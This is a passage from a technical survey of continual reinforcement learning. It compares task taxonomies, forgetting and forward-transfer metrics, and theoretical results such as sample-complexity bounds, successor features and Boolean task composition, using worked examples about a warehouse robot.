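With a stationary driver, the probability of each task stays fixed, though the task itself may differ from day to day. Khetarpal and colleagues can therefore treat multi-task learning as a case of their general problem. Most continual learning experiments have a passive driver. The hybrid case is probably closest to real use but has been studied much less. Zuffer and colleagues list among the field's usual assumptions that the agent cannot choose its next task. This excludes agents that design their own curriculum, which are one of the main examples of an active driver.

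### A changing world or a partly hidden one

A robot may be unable to distinguish a change in the rules from a fixed rule that depends on something it cannot observe, such as the age of its battery.

Khetarpal and colleagues turn this into a formal equivalence for problems in which only transitions and rewards change. Suppose the rules are $p(s' \mid s,a,t)$ and $r(s,a,t)$. Add the clock to the state, and let the agent observe everything except the clock:

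$$\hat{s} = [s, t], \qquad \hat{o} = s$$

The transition rule $p(\hat{s}' \mid \hat{s}, a)$ and reward rule $r(\hat{s}, a)$ no longer change, and the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state.

They also claim the converse, that any partly hidden process is a changing one because the observation and the time together always identify the state. This holds within a single robot's history, since the hidden part had only one value at each moment, but it can fail across robots. If chance decides at the start of a shift whether a robot gets an old or a new battery, two robots can have the same reading at the same minute and still be in different states.

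Adding a clock to the state does not by itself make learning easier, because the agent then never visits the same state twice. The hidden-state view helps in practice when the hidden part repeats. Someone who thinks of the warehouse as changing will usually build a robot that reacts after each change, while someone who thinks of it as having a hidden season can build one that learns, over several years, that bottles come in December. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore think the hidden-state view allows more ambitious methods and cleaner theory, since the larger system has stable long-run behaviour. However, if nothing limits how the rules change, the agent may need to remember its entire history to work out what state it is in.

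Other learners in the environment fit both descriptions. A second robot in the same aisle is part of the surroundings as long as its policy stays fixed. If it starts to learn, a manoeuvre that works for the first robot one week may cause a jam the next. The first robot can treat this change as drift or as a hidden fact about the second robot's policy.

### How much of the past to keep

The tennis player who lost the skill after years without practice suggests that an agent need not stay good at everything it has ever done. Khetarpal and colleagues give a more precise reason for this doubt, starting from the return itself. In a world without episodes, the agent should maximise

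$$J_{\text{continuing}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k}\Big]$$

from wherever it is now. Standard algorithms for episodic tasks stop the sum at the end of the current episode, after $H$ steps. This does no harm if later episodes resemble the current one. If they don't, the agent optimises for the present at the expense of a future that may look more like the past. Their example is a taxi driven by an agent that meets a morning rush, a quiet lunchtime and an evening rush every day. An agent that trains only on the traffic of the moment will unlearn the morning by evening. An agent that knows each period makes up a constant share of its future can balance its updates accordingly.

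On this view, old skills matter in proportion to how likely the agent is to need them again, and forgetting results from short-sighted training. Discounting weakens this account. The share of the total weight beyond step $H$ is $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, that is about 0.00004, so the two objectives are almost identical. A robot that acts once a second would need a discount factor of about 0.99999995 to give December's bottles even half their full weight in July. With the usual discount factors, the return alone gives an agent almost no reason to remember a seasonal skill, so somebody has to decide separately that the skill is worth keeping.

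### Where transfer ends and continual learning begins

The surveys agree that continual learning asks for more than transfer, but they draw the line in different places.

| Survey | Transfer learning | What continual learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Khetarpal and colleagues | Usually a separate policy for each task, known task boundaries, and distinct phases such as pre-training and fine-tuning | Online learning and limited resources |
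| Pan and colleagues | The part of continual learning that ignores forgetting | Keeping earlier abilities |
| Zhu and colleagues | Knowledge moves among a fixed group of tasks, and the agent usually learns when a new one begins | A sequence of tasks that nobody can foresee, and sometimes the need to detect a new task |
| Zuffer and colleagues | Reuse of trained models, often at the price of forgetting | An explicit attempt to avoid that forgetting |

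These criteria can lead to different classifications of the same agent. Progressive networks freeze what they have learned, so they cannot forget, and by the standard of Pan and colleagues they go beyond transfer. But they use a separate network for every task and need to know when each task begins, which Khetarpal and colleagues treat as marks of transfer. They also grow with every task. Pan and colleagues themselves describe them as a stepping stone towards a full continual agent.

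Under Zhu and colleagues' criterion, a robot that meets an unpredictable series of jobs and only ever has to do the latest one well would be a continual learner, even if nobody tests it for forgetting. Pan and colleagues also count this as continual learning, but of a limited kind that resembles transfer. Their wording makes both transfer and multi-task learning, where all the tasks are present at once, special cases of continual learning. In practice, the useful questions to ask about an experiment are whether the agent is told when tasks change, whether its memory grows, and whether anyone tests it on the old tasks.

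The names "lifelong" and "continual" do little to distinguish one line of research from another. Khetarpal and colleagues complain that researchers have used "multi-task", "lifelong" and "continual" interchangeably, and Zuffer and colleagues treat the last two as synonyms. Pan and colleagues found a difference in emphasis between the two, but it is only loose, since *LIBERO* (2023), a robot benchmark with "lifelong" in its title, also measures forgetting. Pan and colleagues also mention a dispute over what should count as continual, since every definition depends on assumptions about task boundaries.

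### Four scenarios and a three-way trade-off

Pan and colleagues sort experiments into four scenarios by how the tasks differ, which tasks the agent is tested on, and whether it knows which task it faces.

| Scenario | How tasks differ | Tested on | Does the agent know the task in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong adaptation | In any way | Only the newest task | The definition leaves this open |
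| Non-stationarity learning | In rewards or transitions, with the same underlying logic | All tasks | Yes |
| Task-incremental learning | Substantially, in both rewards and transitions | All tasks | Yes |
| Task-agnostic learning | In any way | All tasks | No |

A robot that moves from dry floors to wet ones is an example of non-stationarity learning, and one that moves from fetching boxes to driving a forklift is an example of task-incremental learning. The boundary between the two is vague. The survey's formula for non-stationarity learning requires a change in rewards or transitions, while its formula for task-incremental learning requires a change in both. Taken literally, these formulas make every task-incremental sequence an instance of non-stationarity learning too. Only the informal remark about shared logic separates them, and the survey acknowledges that many studies mix scenarios.

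An agent has a substantial advantage if it is told which task it is being tested on. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as hammering and closing a window, that the agent learns in sequence. Its standard agent has a separate output layer for each task, and the task's label determines which layer is used. Without the label, the agent could not choose the right layer, because the 12 numbers it observes do not reveal which task it has. An agent can therefore score well on retention partly because the experimenters tell it which skill to use. Some researchers reserve the word "continual" for agents that cannot see task boundaries and call the easier settings "semi-continual".

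Zuffer and colleagues also divide agents into task-aware and task-agnostic, and they describe how task-agnostic agents can notice a change. In 2018 work by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a network learns to compress and reconstruct images from the environment. While the environment stays the same, the average reconstruction error stays roughly constant. If the objects change colour, the errors shift, and a statistical test (Welch's t-test) flags a new environment. This kind of detector works for changes the agent can see. If a manager added a deduction for energy use, the images would stay the same, so the robot would have to notice the change in its rewards.

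Pan and colleagues also add scalability, the ability to learn many tasks with limited memory and computation, to the usual requirements of stability and plasticity. They picture the three as a triangle in which improving one tends to weaken another. For example, storing a separate policy for every task preserves old skills perfectly, but storage grows with each task, and a new policy gains nothing from the others unless someone connects them.

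Scalability is also the hardest of the three to measure, and it has no standard metric. Papers instead report substitutes such as model size after the last task, the memory used to store experience, the computation used in training, or the number of interactions needed to reach a target score. Two methods can rank differently depending on the substitute. For example, a replay buffer increases memory use but adds no weights to the network.

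### What an agent carries from task to task

The same survey sorts methods by the knowledge they store or transfer:

- **Policy.** The agent keeps its rule for acting, or the value function behind it. It may reuse whole policies, split them into shared and task-specific parts, or merge everything into one network.
- **Experience.** The agent keeps transitions from earlier tasks and trains on them again, or trains a second network to generate imitations of them.
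- **Dynamics.** The agent keeps a model of how the environment responds to its actions. The model may predict the next state directly or work with a learned hidden description of the situation.
- **Reward.** The agent keeps knowledge about what earns reward, such as a learned bonus for approaching the packing table.

Pan and colleagues propose this scheme to replace that of Khetarpal and colleagues, which they consider outdated and poorly matched to reinforcement learning. The older scheme sorts methods by purpose into explicit retention of knowledge, use of structure that tasks share, and learning how to learn. By a rough count of the works cited in Khetarpal and colleagues' 2022 survey, 40.8% concerned shared structure, 40.7% learning to learn, and only 18.5% retention, even though forgetting is the problem that continual learning is best known for.

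Khetarpal and colleagues group replay with methods that protect important weights because both exist to prevent forgetting, whereas Pan and colleagues separate them because replay stores experience and weight protection stores a policy. The newer scheme, from Pan and colleagues, makes it easier to see what will take up memory, but a method can fall into more than one of its categories. The agent 3RL, which combines a replay buffer with a recurrent network that infers the current task, appears under both experience and dynamics.

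They also rate each family for plasticity, stability and scalability. Methods that penalise changes to important weights are rated medium for plasticity, high for stability and low for scalability. Methods that reuse an old policy as the starting point for a new one are rated high for plasticity, low for stability and medium for scalability. The ratings are judgements of general trends, and an individual method may well depart from them.

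### What robots add

Physical robots inevitably face change. Zuffer and colleagues name wear and tear, changes in the surroundings, and changes in the objects a robot handles.

Physical interaction is also slow and expensive, so most researchers train in simulation or on recorded data. However, performance drops when a policy moves from the simulator to a real robot, and recorded data don't show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Zuffer and colleagues nevertheless find some successes on hardware. Xie and Finn (2022) taught a Franka Emika Panda arm ten tasks in sequence, pre-training it for each new task on selected experience from the earlier ones. The survey reports a twofold gain over learning from scratch. Auddy and colleagues (2023) taught a robot a sequence of up to 26 motion skills from demonstrations, without access to the demonstrations for earlier skills.

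The two projects make opposite assumptions about memory. Xie and Finn assume that the robot can store all the experience it collects. Zuffer and colleagues criticise this as hard to scale, and list among the field's common assumptions that data from earlier tasks is no longer available. Many replay methods violate that assumption by design. Results from the two settings are hard to compare because the difficulty of the problem depends heavily on whether a robot may keep its old data, and how much.

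Zuffer and colleagues also list the measures for robots separately from those for other agents. Scores for games and similar environments use the return, whose scale differs from game to game, so researchers divide it by the highest return the agent achieved on that game. Robot benchmarks mostly use the success rate, the fraction of attempts in which the robot reaches its goal. A success rate always lies between 0 and 1, so researchers can average it across tasks directly.

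### Average performance, forgetting and backward transfer

Suppose the warehouse robot learns boxes, then crates, then bottles, and its owners measure its success rate on every task it has met so far:

| After training on | Boxes | Crates | Bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.9 | | |
| Boxes, crates | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Boxes, crates, bottles | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Let $p_{i,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $i$, and let $N$ be the number of tasks. The loss on task $i$ between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence is $d_i = p_{i,i} - p_{N,i}$. In this notation, the definitions that Pan and colleagues give for average performance, forgetting and backward transfer are

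$$A_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} p_{i,j}, \qquad FG = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<N} \max(d_i,\, 0), \qquad BWT = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i<N} d_i$$

The final average is $(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 = 0.53$. The robot has lost 0.6 on boxes and 0.2 on crates since it finished learning each, so average forgetting is 0.4. Backward transfer is −0.4, the same quantity with the sign reversed.

Forgetting and backward transfer are equal in size and opposite in sign only when no old task improves. Suppose performance on boxes had fallen from 0.9 to 0.5 while performance on crates rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Backward transfer would be 0, since the changes cancel, but forgetting would be 0.2, because its formula counts a gain as zero. An agent can therefore have a positive forgetting score even if its average performance on old tasks has not dropped.

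Small differences in the formulas change the results. Wołczyk and colleagues average forgetting over all $N$ tasks, including the last, which the agent has had no chance to forget. The robot's forgetting is then $(0.6 + 0.2 + 0)/3 = 0.27$ instead of 0.4. They also average performance over the whole planned sequence from the start of training. If the robot scores 0 on jobs it has not practised, their average rises from 0.30 to 0.43 to 0.53 as training proceeds, while the average that Pan and colleagues use falls from 0.90 to 0.65 to 0.53. The same robot therefore appears to improve steadily under the first measure and decline steadily under the second.

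Another variant looks at the whole sequence and not just its end. *ACCRUE* (2026), a paper on continual training for robot foundation models, has one measure of each type. Its final forgetting is 0.4 for the warehouse robot. Its "negative backward transfer", which follows *LIBERO*, averages the loss on each task over all later stages:

$$NBT_k = \frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{m=k+1}^{K}(c_{k,k} - c_{m,k})$$

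Here $K$ is the number of tasks and $c_{m,k}$ is the score on task $k$ after stage $m$. For boxes this gives $(0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5$, and for crates 0.2, so the average is 0.35. A higher negative backward transfer is worse, despite the name. Unlike final forgetting, it counts temporary losses, which would matter in a warehouse that needs boxes every day. If the score on boxes went from 0.9 to 0.3 and then returned to 0.9, final forgetting for boxes would be 0, but negative backward transfer would be 0.3.

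None of these formulas accounts for the argument that some skills are not worth keeping. If the warehouse will never handle boxes again and expects 30% crates and 70% bottles, the robot's expected success rate is 0.67, and its large loss on boxes does not affect that rate. Khetarpal and colleagues would also like tests of whether an agent can reuse and combine skills, plan ahead, and handle situations outside its training. They note that researchers mostly judge skill reuse by inspection.

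An agent that never learned much can also have a low forgetting score. For example, a robot that reaches 0.1 on every task and stays there has forgotten nothing. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studies language models trained on one set of automatically checked reasoning problems after another, therefore compares sequential training with joint training on all the tasks, a common yardstick. Zuffer and colleagues call a multi-task agent's performance an upper bound for continual agents, but they also describe an experiment in which the 3RL agent beat an equivalent multi-task learner, so the bound is not strict.

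### Forward transfer and its many definitions

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a new task. Wołczyk and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated too much on forgetting and should give this effect priority. They compare the agent's learning curve on task $i$ with that of an agent that learns only task $i$ from scratch:

$$FT_i = \frac{AUC_i - AUC_i^b}{1 - AUC_i^b}$$

$AUC_i$ is the agent's average success rate while it trains on task $i$, or the area under its learning curve divided by the length of training. $AUC_i^b$ is the same average for an agent that starts from scratch. If $AUC_i$ is 0.6 and $AUC_i^b$ is 0.5, forward transfer is $(0.6 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.2$, so the agent achieved a fifth of the possible improvement over starting from scratch.

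The transfer ratio in Taylor and Stone's survey would also give 0.2 here, but only because the baseline's area is exactly 0.5. The ratio divides the agent's gain over the baseline by the baseline's area, while forward transfer divides it by the difference between 1 and that area. If the agent's area is 0.9 and the baseline's is 0.8, the transfer ratio is 0.125 and forward transfer is 0.5. Forward transfer can never exceed 1, but it has no comparable lower limit. An agent with an area of 0.6 on a task where the baseline reaches 0.9 scores −3, and one such task can pull down the average for a whole sequence.

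Dividing by the remaining room can also reverse a comparison between methods, as *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) warns. For example, on two tasks with baseline areas of 0.5 and 0.9, method A might reach 0.7 and 0.9, and method B might reach 0.6 and 0.97. A has the higher average area (0.80 against 0.785), but B has the higher forward transfer (0.45 against 0.20) because its small gain on the easy task fills most of the room left there.

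Other papers use the name for other quantities. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the agent's own area in the denominator where Wołczyk and colleagues have the baseline's. Zuffer and colleagues set out to reproduce the *Continual World* formula, but print it with the two areas exchanged, so helpful transfer comes out negative. *LIBERO* has no baseline at all: its forward transfer is the average success rate at eleven checkpoints while the agent learns the new task. For the same pair of curves, with areas of 0.6 and 0.5, the four definitions give:

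| Definition | Calculation | "Forward transfer" |
|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues | $(0.6 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$ | 0.2 |
| *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* | $(0.6 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.6)$ | 0.25 |
| Zuffer and colleagues, as printed | $(0.5 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6)$ | −0.25 |
| *LIBERO* | The agent's own average success | 0.6 |

Under the *LIBERO* definition of forward transfer, an agent that learned nothing useful from its earlier tasks would still score 0.5. The score measures transfer only when compared with a single-task agent's score, which is how *ACCRUE* interprets it. *LiMoDE* (2026), another robot paper, computes forward transfer from the maximum success rate, which leaves out how quickly the robot reached it.

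Some measures of transfer do not use the learning curve on the new task. *CORA* (2021), a set of continual benchmarks that includes Atari games, measures zero-shot transfer by comparing the agent's score on a task before it has trained on that task with the score of random play. This avoids training a fresh agent on every task, which would roughly double the computation. But a robot that handles bottles no better than chance before training, then learns to handle them in half the usual time, gets no credit. *MTIL* (2025) also takes a score before training, subtracts a baseline, and reports the result for tasks from *LIBERO*. It notes that *LIBERO*'s own definition may vary slightly, but the two definitions measure different things, and their numbers are not comparable.

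Even papers that use the same forward-transfer formula may average the results differently. Pan and colleagues leave out the first task, which has no predecessor, while Wołczyk and colleagues include it. If forward transfer is 0 on the first of three tasks and 0.2 on the other two, the average is 0.2 without the first task and 0.13 with it. The baseline-normalised formula is still used, for example in *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026).

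Interpreting a forward transfer score also requires an estimate of how much transfer was possible. Wołczyk and colleagues get one by training an agent on one task and fine-tuning it on another, for every pair of their tasks. For each task in the sequence, they take the best transfer result from any earlier task. The average for their 20-task sequence, which runs through ten tasks twice, is 0.46. An agent that remembered everything useful should do at least that well, and one that could combine lessons from several earlier tasks might do better.

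## What can be proved about transfer, generalisation and forgetting

Benchmarks measure transfer and forgetting on the tasks their designers picked, while a theorem covers every task that meets its assumptions. A theorem's value therefore depends on how often real tasks meet those assumptions. The theoretical results are discouraging when two tasks may have nothing in common.

### New states need new experience

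Suppose engineers have a simulator in which the warehouse robot can try any action in any state as often as they like. Theorists call this a generative model. It is a generous assumption, since a real robot has to drive to a shelf before it can practise there. Even so, there is a minimum amount of practice. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that for a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of samples that any algorithm needs in the worst case is proportional to

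$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

Here the agent must estimate every optimal action value to within $\varepsilon$, with failure probability at most $\delta$. Azar and Munos also showed that a simple method, which builds a model of the environment from the samples and then solves it, needs only a constant multiple of this number of samples. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same minimum holds, up to logarithmic factors, for an agent that needs only a good policy, not exact values.

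*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves a version of the lower bound on samples with an explicit constant, 1/96. The bound holds even if the learner divides its samples unevenly. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner needs at least about 105 million samples, an average of 10,500 per state-action pair.

The proofs construct a problem in which nothing generalises. In a simple version, each pair leads with its own probability $q_i$ to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a bad state that gives no reward. The value of the pair is $\gamma q_i/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in the value corresponds to an error of about $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ in $q_i$. Estimating a probability that precisely takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ trials, and a harder construction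 adds the third factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The number of pairs enters the bound because trials of one pair give no information about any other. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) spells out this step for a risk-sensitive version of the problem.

These theorems are about a single task, but the construction also applies to transfer. If the company opens a second hall where every pair has its own probabilities, a robot with perfect knowledge of the first hall still needs as many trials in the second as a new robot would.

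Transfer is easier in real warehouses, because a box weighs the same in the second hall as in the first. The theory can also express this shared structure. For a robot that learns while it works, the usual measure is regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that without shared structure, regret over $T$ steps in episodes of length $H$ is at least of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. If $d$ known features determine the rewards and transitions linearly, the best bound listed in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is of order $Hd\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states. For ten million state-action pairs and 50 features, $\sqrt{SA}$ is about 3,160 and $d$ is 50. New states don't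 increase the bound if the same features describe them. However, the theorem assumes the features are known, and finding them takes most of the effort.

### Successor features

One form of shared structure is a fixed environment in which only the reward changes. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features:

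$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top w$$

Take an agent in a maze that contains coins and gems. The features $\phi$ are the number of coins and the number of gems it picks up in a step, and the weights $w$ are their prices. A new task is a new price list. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \phi_{t+k+1}\Big]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

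because the prices are constant and come out of the sum. The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ holds the successor features, which here are the discounted numbers of coins and gems the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. They obey their own Bellman equation, with features in the place of rewards, so an agent can learn them with ordinary methods such as Q-learning:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

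Successor features $\psi^\pi$ do not depend on the reward weights $w$, so the agent can multiply the stored $\psi^\pi$ of each old policy by the new $w$ to get that policy's exact value on the new task.

Suppose the agent stands at a fork and has two old policies, and the new prices are 1 for a coin and 3 for a gem:

| First move | Policy 1 expects (coins, gems) | Value | Policy 2 expects (coins, gems) | Value |
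|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 2) | 7 |
| Right | (2, 1) | 5 | (0, 2) | 6 |

The largest value in the table is 7, so the agent goes left. Using policy 1 alone, it would go right, for a value of 5. If each coin gave a reward of −1 and each gem a reward of 1, the values would be −4 and 1 on the left and −1 and 2 on the right, and the agent would go right. It needs no practice with either set of rewards.

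### Generalised policy improvement

The rule the agent has just used is called generalised policy improvement. In every state it takes the action with the highest value under any of its old policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The tilde marks an estimate. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the theorem by Barreto and colleagues guarantees, for all states and actions, that

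$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If the values are exact, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the best old policy in every state. At the fork, going left brings at least 7.

The proof resembles the one for ordinary policy improvement. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the largest of the old values. For any old policy $\pi_i$,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s')) = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

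The left side is the value of taking $a$, letting the new rule choose the next action, and collecting the best old value from there. It is at least as large as every old value, so using the new rule for one step never lowers the value. The same argument applies to each further step and, in the limit, to using the rule all the time. Estimation errors add up over these steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they lower the guaranteed value by 2, which would take it from 7 to 5 at the fork.

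The new policy can be strictly better than all the old ones if different old policies are best in different states. The theorem's guaranteed minimum never falls as the library grows, but actual performance can, contrary to Barreto and colleagues' conclusion that a policy built from a larger library performs at least as well as one built from part of it. Suppose two old policies would each collect 5 after a left turn, but in different places along the same path, so that the new policy collects both and earns 10. If a third policy that earns 6 by turning right is added, the agent compares 5 with 6, turns right and earns only 6.

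A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new task. Let $w_i$ be the new weights, $w_j$ the weights of an old task for which the agent has an optimal policy, and $\phi_{\max}$ the largest length of a feature vector. The agent's loss, meaning how far the value of its policy falls short of the best possible value, is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\min_j \lVert w_j - w_i\rVert$$

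The loss is small if the agent has already solved a task with similar weights. If the rewards of two tasks differ by at most $\delta$ per step, their optimal values differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, and so do the values of any fixed policy on the two tasks. The old policy therefore loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on the new task, and the new policy is no worse than the old one.

The bound has the same form as the one by Phillips that gave 20 in the hallway example, and it can be just as loose. If the two maze policies are optimal for the prices (1, 0) and (0, 1), the nearer point to (1, 3) is (0, 1), at a distance of 2.24. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and at most one object per step, the bound is 45, although no policy can earn more than 30. Multiplying all prices by a constant doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the gem policy is also optimal for (0, 3), which is only 1 away and lowers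 the bound to 20. For prices as close as (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the bound is 2. If an agent's library of policies covers the range of likely prices closely enough, the bound is therefore useful for every price list in that range, including lists it was not trained on.

In the accompanying experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and collected objects of three kinds. The objects' rewards changed with each new task, every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks. With successor features, the agent earned more than twice the average return of Fernández and Veloso's policy-reuse method, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. All the agents were told when the task changed, and the two that reused policies stored every policy they learned. On a simulated arm with 12 target positions, training on four of them also improved performance on the other eight.

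*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that generalised policy improvement works with any method of evaluating the old policies, and that successor features only reduce the computation this takes. The follow-up by Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, gives a guarantee in terms of the largest difference between reward functions.

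The assumption of fixed dynamics is harder to relax. Successor features summarise what happens after each action, so a wet floor or a worn gripper makes the stored vectors wrong, and the error enters the guarantee multiplied by $2/(1-\gamma)$. The agent also needs the new task's reward weights $w$. If they are not given, it must first collect some rewards and fit $w$ to them, which is a much smaller problem than learning a policy but still requires experience.

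### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) proves a stronger result for a narrower class of tasks. The tasks must share states, actions and deterministic transitions, and may differ only in the reward for ending at each of a set of goal states. For the full algebra, that final reward must also take one of two values, one for wanted goals and one for unwanted goals.

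Suppose the robot ends each trip at one of three packing tables. Tables A and B have tape, and tables B and C have a label printer. The robot has learned one task of reaching any table with tape and another of reaching any table with a printer. A new order needs both, which only B has. Ordinary value functions don't help, because they give only the value of the best table for each task, which is usually the nearest. If A and C are nearer than B, neither function contains any information about B.

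The remedy is an extended value function $\bar{Q}(s,g,a)$, which has a separate entry for each goal $g$. It gives the value of heading for $g$ in particular, with a large penalty for ending anywhere else. An agent can then combine tasks by arithmetic on these entries:

$$\bar{Q}_{M_1 \wedge M_2} = \min\{\bar{Q}_{M_1}, \bar{Q}_{M_2}\}, \qquad \bar{Q}_{M_1 \vee M_2} = \max\{\bar{Q}_{M_1}, \bar{Q}_{M_2}\}, \qquad \bar{Q}_{\neg M} = \bar{Q}_{\mathcal{U}} + \bar{Q}_{\varnothing} - \bar{Q}_M$$

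Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the task in which every goal is wanted and $\varnothing$ the one in which none is. If each step costs 0.1, a wanted table pays 2 and an unwanted one −0.1, the new order looks like this:

| Table | Steps away | Value, tape task | Value, printer task | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

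The robot correctly goes to B without having trained on the combined task. The method is exact because the reward along the route to a given table is the same in every task. Only the final reward differs, so taking the minimum or maximum of the values is equivalent to taking the minimum or maximum of the final rewards. Four well-chosen base tasks can distinguish 16 goals, which allow $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ different tasks.

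Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that an agent needs to learn only two tasks, $\mathcal{U}$ and $\varnothing$, to use the algebra. Each entry in a task's value function is either the value for a wanted goal or the value for an unwanted one, so these two tasks supply every entry, and the agent looks up the right ones for each new task. With 16 goals, it learns two value functions, whereas the original method learned six. In their experiments, learning the additional base tasks did not lead to better final policies. This makes the result more useful and easier to understand, because the agent transfers its knowledge of how to reach each goal and uses the logic only to select among goals.

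The guarantee fails when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a conveyor takes the robot to A or B in one step, with equal probability. For an order that needs only tape, the conveyor is worth 1.9, and the three-step walk to A is worth 1.7. But the conveyor's entry for each goal includes the large penalty for ending at the other, so the robot walks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every possible set of wanted goals has a different best action in the same state. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so no method that takes the maximum over a modest number of stored value functions can always choose the best action.

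Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that breaking their assumptions made little difference in practice. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found the same in a 16-goal maze where the agent rarely slipped. But as the probability of a slip rose towards 0.5, the returns from both ways of composing tasks fell below the best possible return.

### When the best agents never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines the continual problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. By contrast, an agent that can reach every goal in a fixed maze has nothing left to learn. Making this definition precise requires a way to tell whether an agent has stopped learning.

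They start from a basis, which is any set of behaviours that the agent could settle on. Suppose the warehouse floor is sometimes wet, and the robot has two fixed policies, a quick one for dry floors and a careful one for wet floors. These two policies are the basis. A learning rule looks at everything that has happened so far and picks one of them at each step. The robot reaches the basis if, after some point, it behaves like the same policy forever. A reinforcement learning problem is continual, relative to this basis, if no best agent ever reaches it:

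$$\lambda^* \not\rightsquigarrow \Lambda_B \quad \text{for every } \lambda^* \in \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e)$$

$\Lambda$ is the set of available agents, $\Lambda_B$ is the basis, $e$ is the environment, and $v$ measures performance, such as average reward. The crossed arrow means "never reaches". If the floor dries out for good in spring, the best robot settles on the quick policy and the problem is not continual. If rain keeps returning and the robot cannot see the water, it has to keep switching policies.

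Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent that faces ten tasks in one grid world. The task changes with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent cannot observe which task is active. A Q-learner with a constant learning rate earned a higher average reward than one whose learning rate shrank to zero. The second learner settles on one policy, which is wrong after the next change.

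Whether a problem is continual depends on the basis. If the robot gets a moisture sensor, and the basis includes policies that read it, then "quick when dry, careful when wet" is a single fixed policy and the best robot can stop learning, even though the world has not changed. Abel and colleagues prove that almost every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They respond that any definition of learning needs some such reference, and that in practice the hardware and the network design determine it. The basis is then all the settings of the network's weights, and the learning rule is gradient descent.

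Whether an agent counts as continual also depends on its learning rule. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, notes that an agent can qualify simply because its method adapts its own learning rate, which never falls to zero. The definition doesn't refer to earlier tasks, so an agent that forgets everything after each change can still qualify, and memory matters only if it improves performance.

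### Forgetting under a limited budget

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single objective to replace the separate scores for forgetting, plasticity and memory use. The agent should maximise its long-run average reward, subject to a limit on computation:

$$\max_\pi\; \liminf_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to a computational constraint}$$

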